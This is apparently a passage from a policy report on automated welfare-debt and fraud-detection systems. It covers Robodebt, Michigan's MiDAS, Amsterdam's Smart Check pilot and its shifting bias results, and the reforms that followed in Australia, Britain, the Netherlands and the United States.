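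Giving people notice and reasons would have helped the many who didn't know what they were accused of. A useful notice states the allegation, explains what would disprove it and shows the calculation. A 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would require notices to say when a computer program made the decision. Carney calls this promising but thinks its value depends on whether people receive the information early enough and can understand it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised the same bill for allowing automated decisions in a sensitive area with too few safeguards.

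Even a good notice helps only if the recipient acts on it. Only about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached a tribunal. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI. The study didn't test whether appeals correct mistakes, but both findings suggest that agencies shouldn't rely on appeals as their main protection.

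Keeping the burden of proof on the agency would have prevented far more of the harm. Robodebt could not have raised a debt from averaged income alone, and MiDAS could not have treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud. Agencies find it harder to prove things that no employer or bank records, such as cash earnings or whether two people live as a couple. In those cases they have to send an investigator or accept that some fraud will go unproven.

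### Should collection stop during a dispute?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia not start or continue collecting a debt that is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows it. The US Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits.

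A pause also gives dishonest people time to spend or hide the money. Suppose it costs the agency an average of $150 on each genuine debt of $1,000, and 20 of every 100 disputed debts are false:

Cost of pausing: 80 × $150 = $12,000

Cost per innocent person protected: $12,000 ÷ 20 = $600

The pause is worthwhile if wrongly taking $1,000 from someone does more than $600 of harm, which seems likely for a person on benefits. If 70 per cent of the disputed debts were false, the share Michigan overturned in its review, the cost would fall to about $64 per person.

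The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also wanted to restore a six-year time limit on legal action to recover debts, which Australia had abolished in 2016. This would stop the government from pursuing people over decades-old debts. It would have done little for the first people Robodebt targeted, whose debts went back no more than five years.

### Published rules and independent audits

The Royal Commission also called for agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Carney would allow no exception for commercial secrets. He argues that if no company will sell a system on those terms, the government should build its own, even if this costs more.

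Officials often object that publication helps fraudsters. This is a reasonable concern about risk indicators, since an applicant who knows that round rents attract attention can add a few cents. But it is a poor reason to hide how an agency calculates a debt or what it accepts as evidence. Publishing Robodebt's averaging rule would have helped cheats little, and it would have let lawyers see the flaw much sooner. Even the experienced barrister in the two Federal Court challenges did not know the finer details of how Robodebt worked.

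Agencies often don't look for their own mistakes. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, which published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, that it had never run the code designed to test its model for bias against vulnerable groups. The French family benefits fund confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Australia's computers also misapplied the law on income earned across two benefit fortnights, which produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. Each mistake was small, so a recipient might never have complained, but an auditor could have found the pattern by recalculating a random sample of payments.

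An auditor must also be willing to publish unfavourable findings. In 2017 Australia's Ombudsman left doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its published report on the scheme. A duty to publish such doubts would address that failure more directly than extra powers to demand documents.

### A limit on false accusations

Before launching a system, an agency could commit to stopping it if more than a set share of its accusations proved false. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent. Independent reviewers could check 400 randomly chosen accusations and estimate the share that were false to within about two percentage points. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 cases a week, they could draw that sample from the first week's cases.

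A limit on false accusations would force officials to count the harm that the three programmes left out of their results, but it would not make that harm acceptable. Even if only 5 per cent of the 62,784 findings in Michigan's review had been false, there would have been over 3,100 false accusations. A low overall rate could also hide a high rate in a small group. The agency would therefore need limits on both the total and the rate within each group, and someone independent of the agency would have to decide which accusations were false.

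### Preventing the debt in the first place

If employers report wages every payday, an agency can adjust the benefit at once. It no longer has to guess fortnightly income from an annual total, and the claimant has fewer chances to make a mistake. Australia's tax office and Services Australia now exchange data from such a payroll system, and according to iTnews, they obtained outside legal advice confirming that the exchange was lawful.

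Accurate wage data can still produce a wrong payment. Britain's Universal Credit uses monthly assessment periods and automatic reports from employers. When a payday fell near the end of a period, two months' wages could count as one month's income, and the benefit dropped sharply. In 2020 the Court of Appeal sided with four single mothers and found the government's refusal to fix this irrational. Checks before payment also make honest people wait, and they don't help much with facts that no employer reports, such as who lives in a household. Such checks work best for simple facts that the claimant can see and correct before losing money.

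### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam combined many of these safeguards in Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. City investigators could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, yet more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to reduce the number of investigations, find problems in a larger share of them, and show less bias than its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

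The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check, explains that after the model flagged an application, one employee would confirm that it deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. Its designers chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

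The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

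Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model. A "wrong flag" here means that the application did not warrant investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

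The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. They conflict because the data labelled about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. (Both shares are far above the 7 per cent or so that caseworkers flagged in practice, so the table doesn't show how many people the model would flag in normal use.)

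The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Honest people in each group would still face different risks of being flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group in this data, then among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it would flag about 28 per cent of the Dutch and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch.

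To correct the bias, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 40 of 100 Western applicants' cases and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants' cases. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives both groups the equivalent of 50 problem cases. The designers would also count Western applicants' cases without problems less and non-Western applicants' cases without problems more. The model then no longer learns that non-Western applicants are riskier overall.

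This worked on the test data, but not when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023.

| Who or what chose the cases | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, on test data | About equal | Men, as before |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

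The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which cases to investigate. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low, because more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, a far higher share than among real applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

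Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the gap would be about 22 per cent. A gap at least that large would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. The city might have needed several thousand more applications to be sure, and each wrong flag would have led to a real investigation.

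Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality bias, but this widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not tested. Journalists found the wider gap because the city had shared the model with them and run their tests on its data.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city then went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased.

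The pilot shows that a model can pass its fairness tests on old cases and fail them on new ones, though one short pilot can't prove that a fair model is impossible. The city avoided a larger scandal because it measured the results, had no recovery target to meet and was willing to stop. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the city was solving the wrong problem and asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not claimed it.

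### What does European law require?

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped an earlier Dutch government system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records from many agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had disclosed too little for the court to verify how the model worked, and it did not automatically tell people that they had been flagged. The court was also concerned that SyRI might discriminate, since the government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

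The ruling made secrecy harder to defend, but it was narrow. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments could use new technology to do it. They ruled only on the legislation for one system, so other agencies could keep using their own risk models. The ruling also did not affect the all-or-nothing rule in childcare benefit.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Such systems need risk management, suitable data, records of their operation and human oversight. Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Under the original Act, systems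 that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply.

The Act, which many people expect to prevent a repetition of these scandals, might not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably have covered the Dutch risk classification model, which learned from data.

### What has Australia changed?

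Australia has strengthened several of the checks that failed. A 2025 law requires public servants to help the Ombudsman's investigations. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reports that the bill also made it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance. The tribunal that replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024 can publish important decisions and refer widespread problems to ministers. Under the old system, about 210 rulings went against Robodebt, but none became public through an appeal.

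The new tribunal decides whether to use these powers. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, compared with 4,358 such cases completed in the eight and a half months to June. Most cases raise no new question of law, so publishing a small share is not in itself a failure, but an important ruling could still go unnoticed.

Progress on regulating automation has been slower. In 2023 the government agreed to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate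 automated decision-making*.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says the bill would carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. It would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require them to assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) from the legislation tracker OPAX. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to a report on Chaney's website (2026).

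Carney argues that the reforms so far mostly help individuals correct decisions and do little about why governments adopt bad systems. Departments still have to find savings for the budget, and an agency that delivers benefits but doesn't set policy can do so mainly by cutting its own costs or pursuing overpayments. A measure expected to save billions will also stay secret until the budget, so nobody outside government can object beforehand. He doubts that consulting recipients will solve this, because governments tend to ask for their views after making the main decisions. He prefers a regulator with real powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints, and he wants new systems to begin as trials that officials can still change.

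The reforms deserve a little more credit than this. Officials concealed Robodebt's main defect at the budget proposal stage, and budget proposals must now deal more explicitly with legal advice. But legal advice would not stop a lawful scheme that was harsh or inaccurate. The problems with the Targeted Compliance Framework also support Carney's view, because the department failed to align its software with the law after parliament changed it.

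### Britain's new powers

DWP uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. An internal fairness analysis from February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. *The Guardian* reported the finding that December, after campaigners obtained the document. The version they received did not show which age groups or nationalities were affected. The department had not tested for bias by race or sex. It considered the model reasonable and proportionate because a member of staff makes the final decision.

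DWP did better than Rotterdam and the French fund by testing for bias at all. But outsiders can't judge the size of the problem because the details of the finding were removed. Having a person make the final decision also doesn't compensate people who had to wait longer for an advance because the model had selected them.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act became law in December 2025. It allows DWP to require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules, for instance by holding too much in savings. A bank balance is much better evidence than an averaged income, but it can still mislead if the account holder is looking after a relative's money or has received compensation that the rules ignore. If banks wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 8 million people on Universal Credit, DWP would have about 80,000 false leads. The government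 has said a person will look into each case before DWP acts on it.

The Act also lets DWP take money from the bank accounts of some people who no longer receive benefits and refuse to repay. Officials must first examine bank statements and give the person a chance to object. Amato had no such chance before the Australian government took her tax refund. These protections cover how a debt is collected, so they depend on the department having calculated it correctly. The government expected the new powers to save £1.5 billion over five years, which could again pressure staff to produce savings.

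### Pressure on American states

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing data, and called for federal access to state records on programmes that receive federal money, including unemployment data. Weidinger, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants systems that can exchange data for permanent programmes and the temporary ones that Congress creates in recessions. Such systems would address the weakness that let one person claim in 40 states. They wouldn't ensure that a state contacts the claimant before acting on a match, and the lack of such contact was MiDAS's most serious failing.

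The federal government also wants faster results. In June 2026 the Labor Department told states to combat unemployment fraud or face penalties (ABC News, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud*, 2026). It threatened to withhold federal money (Viviani, *Trump administration warns governors to crack down on unemployment insurance*, 2026). Pandemic losses justify some pressure. But if a state can lose money for missing fraud and loses nothing for accusing honest people, its officials have the same lopsided incentive as Michigan's did.

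Food assistance has a better measure, the payment error rate. It counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so a state can't improve it just by paying everyone less. Under a 2025 law, states with error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5 to 15 per cent of the cost of food benefits, starting in the 2028 fiscal year. However, the rate leaves out people whom the state wrongly refuses altogether, so a state could reduce it by demanding more documents and turning away eligible people who fail to produce them.
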